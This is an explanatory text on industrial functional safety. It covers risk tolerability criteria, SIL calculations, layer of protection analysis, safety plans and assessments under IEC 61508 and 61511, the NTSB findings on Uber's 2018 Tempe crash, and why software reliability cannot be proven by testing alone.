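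The UK government accepted the complaint but chose a milder remedy. In *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), it kept HSE's three regions and promised to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation for the nuclear industry, aiming to finalise the change by the end of 2026. Under a definition that set the factor at 2, the company could decline to improve the vessel if it counted only the lives saved, while a factor of 5 would require the improvement.

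### The French and German rules

The European railway standard EN 50126 describes two other ways to decide how much risk is tolerable. One is the French rule GAMAB (*globalement au moins aussi bon*, "overall at least as good"), which requires a new transport system to be at least as safe overall as a comparable one already in service. Designers may accept more risk in one part of the system if they make up for it in another.

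The German rule, minimum endogenous mortality (MEM), starts from the lowest natural death rate of any age group, that of children aged about 5 to 15. The rule uses a figure of 1 in 5,000 per year for this rate. A new technical system may add at most a twentieth of that to anyone's risk of death, or 1 in 100,000 per year. The fraction is small because people are exposed to many technical systems at once.

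The rules can give opposite answers. The table applies them to two imaginary metro lines, using a passenger's yearly chance of death.

| | Line A: new 1 in 400,000; existing 1 in 1,000,000 | Line B: new 1 in 50,000; existing 1 in 20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| GAMAB | Reject: worse than the existing line | Accept: better than the existing line |
| MEM | Accept: below 1 in 100,000 | Reject: above 1 in 100,000 |
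| ALARP | Accept only if further reduction would be grossly disproportionate | Accept only if further reduction would be grossly disproportionate |

Line A is safe by most standards, but GAMAB rules it out because passengers already have something safer. Line B would more than halve the present risk but still fail MEM, so a country that applied MEM strictly would have to keep the more dangerous old line or pay for a new one safer than Line B. Judging either line under ALARP requires cost figures.

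HSE's discussion of how regulators set limits helps to explain the disagreement. MEM resembles what HSE calls an equity-based criterion, under which everyone has a right to a certain level of protection. HSE objects that such criteria can lead regulators to plan for unrealistic worst cases at great expense. GAMAB is closer to a technology-based criterion, which uses the best current practice as its standard. HSE notes that such a criterion, if applied without regard to cost, could force furniture makers to keep their workshops as clean as a medicine factory. GAMAB also requires an existing system for comparison, so it gives little guidance on a system with no counterpart in service.

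A third approach, pure cost-benefit analysis, sets no upper limit on the risk to any one person. ALARP, as HSE applies it, combines all three approaches, with a fixed limit on risk, a weighing of costs below that limit, and good practice throughout.

### From a tolerable risk to a safety integrity level

Once a company has a tolerable level, the next step is arithmetic. The vessel's outlet valve closes by mistake about once a year, and without protection each closure could end in an explosion. In Lundteigen's example, the company tolerates one explosion in 1,000 years. The risk reduction factor is the unprotected risk divided by the tolerable risk. The severity is the same in both cases, so only the frequencies matter:

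Risk reduction factor = 1 per year ÷ 0.001 per year = 1,000

The team divides this factor between the protections, assigning 100 to the electronic shutdown function and 10 to the mechanical relief valve. The two factors multiply because the relief valve is needed only when the shutdown function has failed. In 1,000 years the outlet valve closes 1,000 times. The shutdown function fails on 10 of those occasions, and the relief valve also fails on one of those 10.

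The probability of failure on demand (PFD) is 1 divided by the risk reduction factor, so the shutdown function needs a PFD of 0.01 and the relief valve one of 0.1. PFD is an average over time, because a hidden fault can go unnoticed until the next test, and the chance that the function has already failed grows between tests. For a single component with a constant failure rate, the PFD is approximately the rate of hidden dangerous failures multiplied by half the interval between tests. A component that fails this way once in 50 years on average, and is tested every year, has a PFD of 0.02 × ½ = 0.01. Testing it every six months would halve the PFD.

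IEC 61508 groups these targets into the four safety integrity levels (SILs).

| SIL | Low demand: PFD | Low demand: risk reduction factor | High demand or continuous: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.00001 to below 0.0001 | Above 10,000, up to 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to below 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 0.0001 to below 0.001 | Above 1,000, up to 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 0.001 to below 0.01 | Above 100, up to 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ |
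| 1 | 0.01 to below 0.1 | Above 10, up to 100 | 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ |

The hourly rates apply to functions that act often or all the time, such as railway signalling, where a failure can cause danger almost at once. A year has 8,760 hours, so the SIL 1 band runs from about one dangerous failure in 11 years to one in 114 years. At SIL 4, the highest permitted rate is about one in 11,400 years. The two scales roughly agree for a function that has to act once a year, because a PFD of 0.1 then means one dangerous event in 10 years.

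The vessel falls on two boundaries. It has exactly one demand a year, which IEC 61508 counts as low demand, though Lundteigen's wording would make it high demand. A literal reading of the table puts a PFD of exactly 0.01 in SIL 1, but Lundteigen treats it as SIL 2, the stricter choice. The relief valve gets no SIL because it is purely mechanical.

A safety integrity level (SIL) sets a band of failure probabilities and also determines how strict the requirements for hardware, software, procedures and tools will be. The probability of failure on demand (PFD) alone leaves out some kinds of failure, depends on uncertain data, and gives designers little guidance on how to write software or organise the work.

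Teams can often choose how to divide the factor. Lundteigen gives another case in which a dangerous event occurs every 5 years and the company tolerates one every 10,000 years, a factor of 2,000. One function with a PFD of 0.0005 would be enough, but it would have to meet SIL 3. A SIL 2 function with a PFD of 0.01, together with a different kind of protection that fails one time in 20, gives the same total reduction. Neither option leaves a margin for uncertainty.

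SIL 4 is the highest level on the scale. If the required PFD is below 0.00001, the team should assume it is unachievable and redesign the equipment. Some industries consider even SIL 4 unrealistic, but railway signalling relies on it because railways have few other protections to reduce the risk.

These calculations assume that a function which operates will also succeed. Fowler breaks the assumption down in a formula:

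Actual risk reduction = greatest possible reduction − reduction lost when the function fails to act − new risk when it acts wrongly

The greatest possible reduction is what a function would achieve if it never failed, and it depends on what the function does and how well. Suppose that in one of every 500 closures the pressure rises too fast for either protection. The vessel would then burst about once in 500 years however reliable the protections were, and the target of 1,000 would be out of reach. The last term covers new risk, such as a shutdown at the wrong moment that sends a surge through the equipment upstream. Fowler advises making the target PFD cover all the ways a function can fail to keep people safe, including those in which it operates as built.

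### Adding up several causes

The vessel can burst for reasons other than a closed outlet valve. Layer of protection analysis (LOPA), developed by the US Center for Chemical Process Safety, covers them all. In a workshop, specialists in the plant's design and operation fill in a table with one row for each cause, taking the causes and existing protections from the hazard and operability study. In each row, they multiply the frequency of the cause by the probability that each protection fails, and then they add up the results.

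In Lundteigen's example, the company tolerates one explosion in 10,000 years, but the existing protections only reduce the rate to one in 833 years. The rows below are illustrative and add up to the second rate.

| Cause | Times per year | Control system fails | Shutdown function fails | Relief valve fails | Explosions per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlet valve closes by mistake | 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
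| Gas flows back from other equipment | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.0001 |
| Fire heats the vessel | 0.001 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.0001 |
| Total | | | | | 0.0012, or one in 833 years |

A 1 means that the protection gets no credit. The control system gets none in the first row because its own valve caused the problem. The shutdown function gets none in the last two rows because closing the inlet doesn't protect against a fire or gas that enters from the other side. Where an ordinary control system does help, the team may assume at best that it fails one time in 10. Claiming a lower failure rate would mean treating it as a safety function, even though it wasn't built to the rules for one.

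The total would exceed a limit of one in 1,000 years, even though the first row alone would meet it and the other two causes are rare.

To reach one explosion in 10,000 years, the plant must reduce the rate by a further factor of 12. Lundteigen adds a second electronic function, which opens valves to release the vessel's contents to the flare. It protects against all three causes and has a PFD of 0.05, so the total falls to 0.0012 × 0.05 = 0.00006 explosions per year, or about one in 16,667 years. The new function needs only SIL 1. The team could instead have improved the existing protections, which is sometimes wiser because every new function makes the plant more complicated.

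### Why the layers must be independent

Multiplying probabilities is valid only if the failure of one protection doesn't make the failure of the next more likely. Suppose the designers save money by connecting the new function to the pressure sensor that the shutdown function already uses. If the sensor reads too low, neither function acts.

Suppose this happens on 5 of every 1,000 demands, which is half of the shutdown function's failures. Each function keeps its own PFD of 0.01 or 0.05, so nothing looks wrong when an engineer checks them one at a time. But with the shared sensor, both fail together on about 5.2 of every 1,000 demands, compared with 0.5 if their sensors were separate. The relief valve still stops nine in ten of these, but the total rises from 0.00006 to about 0.00053 explosions per year (one in roughly 1,900 years), which is about five times the plant's limit.

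Engineers try to prevent this by separating the protections. In Lundteigen's design, the new function has its own controller. The function does much the same job as the relief valve but uses different technology, so an electronic fault is unlikely to disable both.

Separate equipment does not protect against a systematic failure, such as a pressure limit set too high for both electronic functions. If the same crew maintains every layer, it may also repeat one wrong adjustment on all of them. A LOPA total is therefore more believable when its protections differ in design, location and maintenance than when several similar devices each contribute a factor of 10.

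### Who decides for people who did not choose the risk?

Cost-benefit analysis compares total costs with total benefits, but the people who save money are often not the people in danger. When a chemical company decides against a safety measure, its owners and customers gain, while a family living next to the plant faces a higher risk from an explosion. The family did not agree to this risk and may get nothing in return.

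HSE has several answers. No benefit to others can normally justify a risk above the ceiling, and the ceiling for the public is a tenth of the ceiling for workers. Assessors also have to consider the people most exposed, such as a child who is always at home in the house closest to the plant, because an average over the whole town would hide that child's risk. And the company must show why it should not do more.

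These answers limit how unfairly a risk may fall on someone, but they do not show that the person has agreed to it. For consent, HSE relies on politics and public consultation. Its limit of one disaster with 50 deaths in 5,000 years comes from the case of the industrial installations on Canvey Island, in the Thames estuary. Parliament discussed reports on the danger to people living nearby, and ministers judged the danger just tolerable after improvements. HSE then based its limit for major industrial sites elsewhere on that judgement, although people living near those sites had taken no part in it. HSE cautions against using the limit for very different risks, such as a burst dam.

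Consultation sometimes leads to more protection than the level of risk alone would justify. After four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993, the public supported compulsory licences for companies that run adventure activities, and the rules came into force in 1996 even though the recorded risk of death was low. The average yearly risk of death from gas in the home was also low in the late 1990s, at about 1 in 1.5 million, which is within HSE's broadly acceptable region. HSE still took action against landlords who skipped safety checks, because the danger fell on their tenants.

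Fingleton thinks government should judge how society values the benefits and risks of nuclear power, and regulators should carry out that judgement. In his view, regulators have had to decide too much of this because ministers left a gap. The government responded by asking an independent panel of experts to define the regions for the nuclear industry by June 2026. That fits awkwardly with his argument, since experts have no better claim than regulators to speak for society. According to the Nuclear Industry Association's *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new safety rules*, the panel's findings are to feed into ONR's revised principles for assessing safety. ONR's *Consultation Document* (2026) opened a draft of the principles to public comment in July.

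More political control is also dangerous, because a government that wants power stations built quickly has an interest in calling their risks tolerable. 39 Essex Chambers' *A “Radical Reset” or Regulatory Recalibration?* (2026) raises the possibility that regulators could become less independent. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed in 2026 to stop using a related principle, that radiation doses should be "as low as reasonably achievable". In the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* (2026), the physicist Edwin Lyman objected that workers and the public would receive more radiation so that the industry could save money.

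## What does the safety plan prescribe, and who checks it?

Because a reliability calculation reveals little about mistakes in the specification or the software, the standards also regulate how a company organises the work. The central document is the safety plan, which states what safety activities the company will carry out, who will do them, how and when, and what evidence each will produce.

### What goes into the plan

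Under IEC 61511, the process industry's standard, the plan covers the safety system's design and operation. Lundteigen explains that it includes every analysis and test, when each is done and who is responsible. The company must also arrange independent reviews, coordinate with cybersecurity specialists, train its staff regularly, and record and analyse failures. These duties are the same at every SIL.

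A company that develops software under IEC 61508 needs a more detailed plan. The 61508 Association, an industry body, publishes guidance for developers and assessors called *CASS TOEs for Software Assessment in Relation to IEC 61508-3:2010*. The guidance advises developers to plan how they will buy, develop, integrate, verify, validate and modify the software. An assessor checks that the plan identifies the people in each role, the documents they will produce and the procedure for changes. The plan also needs a record of its review and approval, and a revision number so that people can tell which version the team followed.

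ISO 26262 likewise requires a safety plan for cars, and a safety manager updates it and tracks progress against it. According to IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2026), the 2021 edition of IEC 62061 introduced a functional safety plan for machine control systems and added rules on the independence of the people who verify and validate those systems. IEC 62061 does not cover the design of complex programmable components, so a machine builder's plan deals mostly with choosing, connecting and configuring components that another company developed.

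The table is a short sample plan for the vessel's shutdown function at SIL 2. It covers everything from the pressure sensors through the controller to the inlet valve, but not the mechanical relief valve. A functional safety lead is responsible for the plan and keeps records showing that each person has the training or experience for their task. A real plan would name each person.

| Activity | Method | Who | When | Evidence |
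|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specify the safety requirements | Derive them from the hazard and risk analysis | Safety engineer, with a process engineer as reviewer | Before detailed design | Approved specification, review record |
| Choose the components | Use certified devices within the limits in their manuals | Instrument engineer | During detailed design | Certificates, manuals, PFD calculation |
| Configure the software | Use certified function blocks | Programmer trained on this controller | After design approval | Numbered program version |
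| Verify the software | Review against a checklist; test parts, then the whole | Second programmer, who wrote none of it | After each step | Review notes, test records |
| Validate at the plant | Simulate high pressure in every operating mode and time the valve | Test engineer and plant operators | Before the explosive mixture enters | Results against pass criteria |
| Assess | Sample documents, interview staff | Assessor from another department | After specification, after design, before start-up, then every five years | Report with a person responsible for each finding |
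| Operate and maintain | Test yearly, record every failure | Trained maintenance crew | Throughout operation | Test records, updated PFD |
| Make changes | Analyse the impact, then return to the phase affected | Safety lead approves | Before each change | Change request, analysis, repeated tests |

### How the SIL determines the methods

IEC 61508 contains many tables of techniques, with a mark for each technique at each SIL. Lundteigen explains what the marks require of an engineer:

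- Mandatory (M): use the technique.
- Highly recommended (HR): use it, or explain why not.
- Recommended (R): use it, or choose something with similar capabilities. No explanation is necessary.
- Not recommended (NR): avoid it, or justify using it.
- A dash: the standard gives no advice for or against.

These extracts follow Lundteigen's adaptation of two tables, one for system design and one for programming. "Low", "medium" and "high" refer to how effective the technique must be at preventing or revealing systematic faults.

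| Technique | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project management with rules for development and testing | M, low | M, low | M, medium | M, high |
| Documentation of each development step | M, low | M, low | M, medium | M, high |
| Modules of limited size with well-defined interfaces | HR, low | HR, low | HR, medium | HR, high |
| Well-tried components* | R, low | R, low | R, medium | R, high |
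| Inspections and walk-throughs* | –, low | R, low | R, medium | R, high |
| Mathematical (formal) methods* | –, low | R, low | R, medium | R, high |
| Programming language that lets the compiler check how the program uses data | HR | HR | HR | HR |
| Systematic or automated checks for error-prone code | – | – | HR | HR |
| Certified programming tools | HR | HR | HR | HR |

*The team must choose at least one technique from a group that includes these.

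Very little changes between SIL 1 and SIL 2 in this extract. The larger change comes at SIL 3, where the same techniques have to be more effective and checks for error-prone code become highly recommended. A SIL 3 team with no suitable tool for those checks could instead have two engineers inspect every line by hand, and would record why it chose this method. The 61508 Association expects the assessor to judge whether such a substitute is appropriate for the SIL.

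The Association also describes three levels of rigour, which come from an advisory annex to the software part of IEC 61508. At the first level, engineers have few or no objective criteria for accepting a result, as when they judge that they have tested enough. The second level requires objective criteria, such as a minimum share of the code that the tests must run. The third requires systematic reasoning, such as a mathematical proof. The annex suggests the first level for SIL 1 and 2, the second for SIL 3 where it is available, and the highest available for SIL 4. Much of the evidence for the vessel's SIL 2 software may therefore rest on the judgement of experienced people.

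The SIL also affects how much redundancy the hardware needs. IEC 61508 sets a minimum number of faults that each part of a safety function must survive, whatever the PFD calculation shows, because the failure rates used in that calculation can be too optimistic. The minimum depends on how well engineers understand the component's behaviour and on what share of its failures are safe or quickly detected. In Lundteigen's example, that share is 95% for the vessel's controller, so one controller is enough at SIL 2. One valve is also enough, although its share is only 62%, because the rules are more lenient for simple, well-understood technology. The pressure sensor is more complex and its share is only 85%, so the design needs a second sensor.

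A manufacturer with extensive field data can use a different route that allows a single sensor. The certification company exida suggests 30 million hours of operation in at least 10 applications. With 1,000 devices in use, that would take 3.4 years, and a software upgrade could invalidate the data.

Most engineers do not work through all the tables for each project. Manufacturers turn the requirements into manuals and programming tools, which an outside company certifies. For example, ABB's manual for its AC 800M safety controller permits sequential function charts, which show a program as a series of steps, only up to SIL 2. When a programmer breaks a rule, the tool may prompt for an acknowledgement or block the program from loading, depending on the rule and the SIL.

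### From a requirement to a test

Before detailed design, engineers write the safety requirements specification. It contains everything a designer needs to know about the safety functions, and the company keeps it up to date until it dismantles the system. IEC 61511 lists nearly 30 items for it to cover. Several are easy to forget, such as how operators reset a safety function after a shutdown, how often it may shut the plant down unnecessarily, and whether a valve must keep working in a fire. A second, more detailed specification covers the software.

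Each requirement needs its own number, so engineers can trace it back to a hazard and forward to a test. The table follows one requirement for the vessel. The half-second limit and the card numbers come from Lundteigen's examples, and the other values are illustrative.

| Document | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | Outlet valve closes by mistake; vessel may burst above 20 bar |
| Safety requirement 1 | Close the inlet valve within 10 seconds when the pressure reaches 16 bar |
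| Software requirement 1.1 | Send the closing command within half a second when either sensor reads 16 bar |
| Detailed design | First sensor on input card 2, channel 5; valve on output card 4, channel 2 |
| Software test | Feed in a 16-bar signal for each sensor in turn; time the command |
| Validation test | Apply 16 bar to each sensor in turn at the plant; time the valve until it is fully closed |

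The 61508 Association (2024) publishes a template that assessors fill in as they check a team's evidence. Under this template, every software safety requirement needs a validation test, so a requirement that the team added but forgot to test is easy to find. The team must write down each test's inputs, expected outputs and pass criteria in advance. Assessors also look for requirements that have been rewritten many times, because this may mean that the engineers had trouble agreeing on what the function should do.

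Developers often picture this work as a V. They work down the left side from the software requirements to the architecture, the division into modules, the design of each module and finally the code. They then work up the right side, testing each module, then the modules together, then the complete software, and finally validating it.

In verification, engineers check the result of each step against what the previous step required, such as the code against the module design. In validation, they check whether the software achieves what safety requires. Both can miss a mistake in the specification, such as a pressure limit of 26 bar instead of 16, because engineers usually base later documents and tests on that specification.

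The V-model therefore includes an early validation of the specification. The 61508 Association also expects the software developer to review the requirements, or the developer's peers to do so if the developer wrote them. These reviews may matter more than many of the later tests, because HSE traced 44% of the 34 control system incidents it studied to the specification.

Engineers must also analyse the effects of a change before they make it. They need a system that prevents unauthorised changes and lets them rebuild earlier versions of the software, so they must keep the old development tools as well as the code. Someone could change the vessel's pressure limit in a minute at a keyboard, but Lundteigen notes that a new limit may require the team to revise the hazard analysis.

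### Who checks the work?

A functional safety assessment is an independent review of whether the project has met the standard's requirements. The higher the SIL, the greater the distance IEC 61508 expects between the assessor and the project. The 61508 Association gives these minimum levels for software:

| Assessor | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent person | HR | HR for familiar designs | NR | NR |
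| Independent department | – | HR for novel or complex designs | HR for familiar designs | NR |
| Independent organisation | – | – | HR for novel or complex designs | HR |

An independent person has no part in the work under review and no direct responsibility for it. An independent organisation has separate management and resources, but it may belong to the same company. A large manufacturer can therefore assess even a SIL 4 product internally if it has a sufficiently separate group with the right skills. A small company may have to hire an outsider even for a SIL 1 product if all its experts worked on the project.

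IEC 61511 describes five stages of assessment for a process plant:

| Stage | When it takes place |
|---|---|
| 1 | After the team has set the SILs and written the first safety requirements specification |
| 2 | After detailed design, before installation |
| 3 | After installation and commissioning, before start-up |
| 4 | At regular intervals during operation, for example every five years |
| 5 | Before the owner dismantles the system |

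Stages 3 and 4 are mandatory, but stage 3 is the only assessment that the company must carry out before start-up. Lundteigen notes that stages 1 and 2 are often recommended because serious design errors can be expensive to correct later. If the first assessment takes place at stage 3, the assessor may have to ask the company to redesign equipment that is already in place.

One or two people typically spend a few days preparing an assessment, then one or two days on visits and interviews. They cannot read everything, so they sample the main documents: the safety plan, the hazard analysis, the risk calculations, the safety requirements specification and the training records. For the vessel, they might ask whether the inlet valve stays closed until an operator resets the function, and whether the two pressure sensors use separate input cards so that one broken card cannot disable both.

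The 61508 Association tells assessors to choose difficult requirements for their sample, such as those involving timing, complex logic, mathematical algorithms or recent changes. If they find problems, they should look at more requirements in the same area. This makes better use of a short visit than a random sample would, but it depends on the assessor knowing where problems tend to occur.

### What a certificate covers

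Outside companies mostly certify products such as sensors and controllers. TÜV SÜD, a German testing company, certified ABB's controller under both IEC 61508 and IEC 61511. The IEC does not certify anything and accepts no responsibility for what certification companies do.

A plant owner can't create a SIL 2 function just by buying SIL 2 components, because the failure probabilities of the components add up. Suppose the vessel's sensors have a combined PFD of 0.004, the controller 0.001 and the valve 0.007. Each figure is within the SIL 2 band, but the total is 0.012, which is only SIL 1. The components must also suit the job. Lundteigen points out that a perfectly reliable level sensor is no help if its measuring principle does not work in that tank.

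Regulators can also ask for more than a certificate. HSE took part in meetings on The 61508 Association's guidance, but its inspectors do not have to accept such an assessment as enough evidence that software is safe.

### Checking continues in operation

The PFD at start-up is a prediction based on data from elsewhere. Once the plant is running, the owner records failures and sorts them by whether they were dangerous and whether the system itself detected them. At regular intervals, specialists use the dangerous failures that the system did not detect to recalculate the failure rate and the PFD.

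Suppose the owner has 20 inlet valves of the same type on similar vessels and tests them once a year. The design assumed that each valve would have a hidden dangerous failure once in 50 years. The example ignores the sensors and controller to keep the arithmetic simple. In five years, the crews find four failed valves.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Experience collected | 20 valves × 5 years | 100 valve-years |
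| Failures expected | 100 ÷ 50 | 2 |
| Failure rate observed | 4 ÷ 100 | 0.04 per year |
| PFD with yearly tests | 0.04 × ½ | 0.02 |
| PFD with tests every six months | 0.04 × ¼ | 0.01 |

The observed PFD is twice the 0.01 that the vessel needs, so the owner should test every six months or replace the valves. More frequent testing does not make the valves more reliable. The evidence is also weak, because even if the original failure rate were correct, the crews would find four or more failures by chance about one time in seven. When results are better than expected, the owner may test less often to save money, but a small sample can be misleading then too.

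When the vessel's shutdown function is out of service, for example because technicians have switched it off for a repair, the owner must also make sure that another safeguard is in place and monitored until the function is working again.

### What the third edition changes

According to The 61508 Association's *Standards Development*, the third edition of IEC 61508 should be available in early 2027. Apart from its provisions on AI, three changes concern the safety plan and its checks.

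IEC has added more detailed competence requirements to Part 1, which were not on its list of changes for the 2025 draft. It has also added a mandatory annex on independence. The draft version of this annex has separate tables for verification, for validation, and for audit and assessment, so a company must consider how independent its reviewers and testers are, as well as its assessors.

IEC has also clarified the difference between the SIL that a function requires and the systematic capability that a component achieves. The required SIL comes from the risk and applies to a whole safety function, such as closing the vessel's inlet. Systematic capability is a rating of how well a component's development guards against systematic failures. Engineers often mix up the two when they speak of a "SIL 2 sensor". The 2025 draft notes that IEC 61508 can be applied to part of a safety function but does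 not give that part a final SIL. In Part 2, IEC makes the same distinction and clarifies the rules on tracing requirements.

### Uber's test cars in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving unit, the Advanced Technologies Group (ATG), hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

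The car detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. Its software classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, it ignored her earlier positions, so it never predicted that she would cross in front of the car. It recognised an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. ATG had designed the software to wait one second before braking hard, in case of a false alarm, and not to brake hard at all if hard braking could no longer prevent a collision. ATG relied on the operator in the driver's seat to step in, but she was looking down at her phone, which was streaming a television show.

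The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It found that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react. The contributing factors it listed were several failings at ATG, the pedestrian's crossing away from a crosswalk, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

ATG had more than 1,000 employees but no formal safety plan, no safety department and no dedicated safety manager. The head of operations also had the safety manager's duties but no experience in safety management.

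ATG's risk assessment was also inadequate. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and its operators trained for pedestrians who cross away from crosswalks. But nobody had made sure that this hazard became a software requirement, and ATG had not designed the software to anticipate such pedestrians. ATG had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking, because the Volvo system's radar might interfere with ATG's, without fully replacing the system's functions. About five months before the crash, ATG went from two operators per car to one, which let it run more cars.

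A single operator needed closer supervision, but supervisors rarely looked at the videos from the in-car cameras. When they did, they identified 18 operators who had broken the phone ban between April 2017 and February 2018. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed videos of the operator in the Tempe crash, who spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards her phone.

A written plan alone might not have prevented the crash. ATG had written rules on phones and drug tests but applied them inconsistently. It also needed evidence that people were following the rules and an independent person to check that evidence. No law required either. Arizona did not require companies to apply for permission to test, and safety reports to NHTSA were voluntary.

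ATG stopped testing on public roads after the crash and resumed in December 2018 with many changes:

| | At the time of the crash | After testing resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Safety organisation | No safety department | Separate safety department under an experienced manager |
| Operators per car | One | Two |
| Checks on attention | Occasional review of videos | Camera system that alerts the operator and a supervisor |
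| Volvo's emergency braking | Off | On |
| ATG's emergency braking | One-second delay; no hard braking if a collision was unavoidable | No delay; brakes even if this only reduces the impact |
| Pedestrians away from crosswalks | Not anticipated | Anticipated, using their earlier positions |
| Maximum test speed | 45 mph | 25 mph |

In ATG's own simulation of the crash, the new software braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the woman. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle safety organisation, recreated the crash independently of Uber on a closed course, using a standard Volvo of the same model with its emergency braking switched on. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

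The NTSB recommended that ATG, Uber's self-driving unit, finish setting up a safety management system with safety policies, risk management, continuing checks and training. ATG expected this to take until 2024. In August 2020, Uber promised to publish more information about the safety of its self-driving cars (Laing, 2020, *Uber Expands Self-Driving Safety Report After NTSB Slams Culture*). The NTSB closed its recommendation in April 2024 (NTSB, *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*), after another developer had bought the unit.

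## Why is following the process accepted as evidence of safety?

The case against Uber's self-driving unit assumed that dangerous failures are less likely when work is planned and independently checked. IEC 61508 depends on the same assumption. An assessor who finds that a team followed the methods for SIL 3 will usually accept its software for a SIL 3 function, although nobody has measured how often that software fails.

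The argument for this practice has four steps:

1. Software failures are systematic, so data on worn components cannot predict them.
2. For the most critical functions, the tolerable failure rate is so low that no practical amount of testing can confirm it before the system enters service.
3. Engineers know methods that prevent mistakes or reveal them, such as independent review, so the standards tell developers to use them.
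4. Where more is at stake, developers must use more of these methods or apply them more strictly.

Specialists mostly accept the first two steps but disagree about what a company may conclude once it has done the work. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, accept that the methods may well reduce the number of faults but see no scientific basis for claiming that a particular set of precautions achieves a particular failure rate.

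### How much testing would be enough?

Software can have a failure rate even though a program in a given state always responds to the same input in the same way. Butler and Finelli (1993) explain in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that the randomness comes from the program's inputs. An aircraft or a plant feeds the program an unpredictable stream of inputs, and occasionally one triggers a mistake.

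Suppose a safety function fails on any one demand with probability p, and the demands are independent. It then survives n demands with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For 99% confidence that the true figure is below p, testers need enough failure-free demands that a function as bad as p would have had at most a 1% chance of surviving them all:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.01, so n = ln 0.01 ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ 4.6 ÷ p

If a function in continuous use fails r times per hour on average, the probability that it runs for t hours without failing is e^(−rt). This probability falls to 1% at t ≈ 4.6 ÷ r. The table applies both formulas to the upper limit on the failure rate for each SIL.

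| SIL | PFD below | Failure-free demands needed | Dangerous failures per hour below | Failure-free operation needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 44 | 10⁻⁵ | 53 years |
| 2 | 0.01 | 460 | 10⁻⁶ | 525 years |
| 3 | 0.001 | 4,600 | 10⁻⁷ | 5,250 years |
| 4 | 0.0001 | 46,000 | 10⁻⁸ | 52,500 years |

Civil aviation requires catastrophic failures to occur less than once in a billion hours, which would take about 525,000 years of testing to show. The requirement is still reasonable. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) notes that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of one such failure over 30 years, and that an aircraft has many critical systems.

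Testing many copies at once helps, but not enough. Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, a stricter requirement than SIL 4. On average, a single unit would run for 1.14 million years before its first failure. With 10,000 units running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years. Products sold in large numbers can accumulate hours faster. A million cars driven for an hour a day would need about 15 months to reach the 460 million hours for SIL 4, but the public would be using them before the testing was complete.

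Functions that act only on demand are much easier to test. The pressure vessel's shutdown function faces about one real demand a year, but engineers can simulate a rise in pressure whenever they like. If each simulation takes a minute, they can run 460 in a working day, or 46,000 in about a month running nonstop. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508 highly recommends such statistical testing for validating SIL 4 software, though the standard also warns that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argues that a company that only follows a standard when it could also measure reliability may miss chances to reduce risk.

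The numbers are valid only if the tests resemble real use. If the simulated pressure always rises smoothly but the real pressure sometimes jumps, 46,000 successes are little evidence that the software handles jumps correctly. Testers also need a reliable way to tell whether each response was correct, and they have to start counting again if a programmer changes the software.

### Can engineers get round the limit?

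Testers can fix faults as they find them and use the trend to predict how reliable the program will become. This works for modest targets. But faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first, so each later fix takes longer to find and brings less improvement. In Littlewood and Strigini's data from a command and control system, after 40 failures the total testing time was 22 times the program's mean time to failure at that point. After 130 failures, it was 70 times. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the trend for a program in an earlier experiment and estimated that reaching the aviation target would have required removing 23 faults, the last of which would have taken about 340,000 years to find.

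Another idea is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and use the majority output. If each of three versions fails on one input in a million, and they fail independently, two or more will fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Some inputs are harder than others, and programmers working separately tend to make mistakes on the same ones.

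A mathematical proof can show that a program matches its specification, but, like ordinary tests, it would not reveal a wrong pressure limit in the specification.

The aviation industry's software standard left out numerical targets for software errors because the available methods did not give trustworthy results. It relied on good practice and documentation instead. Littlewood and Strigini accepted that nobody could demonstrate that such targets had been met, but objected that good practice and documentation were not sufficient evidence either. They preferred to design systems that depend less on their software. British nuclear guidelines of the time did this by assuming that safety-critical software fails at least once in 10,000 demands, however well its developers had worked. A plant that needs more protection must then get it from something else, such as the vessel's mechanical relief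 valve.

### How process can count as evidence

In Bayesian statistics, people start with a prior, a probability that reflects what they already believe, and revise it as evidence comes in. This lets them give credit for good development work without treating it as a measurement of the failure rate.

The simplest version of the argument relies on a method's track record. Suppose a company starts out knowing nothing about how often its method succeeds, then succeeds with it on all of n similar projects. Littlewood and Strigini give the probability that the next project also succeeds as (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). Eight successes in a row give a probability of 0.9, and the company would need 98 in a row to reach 0.99. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that process alone could support only modest claims.

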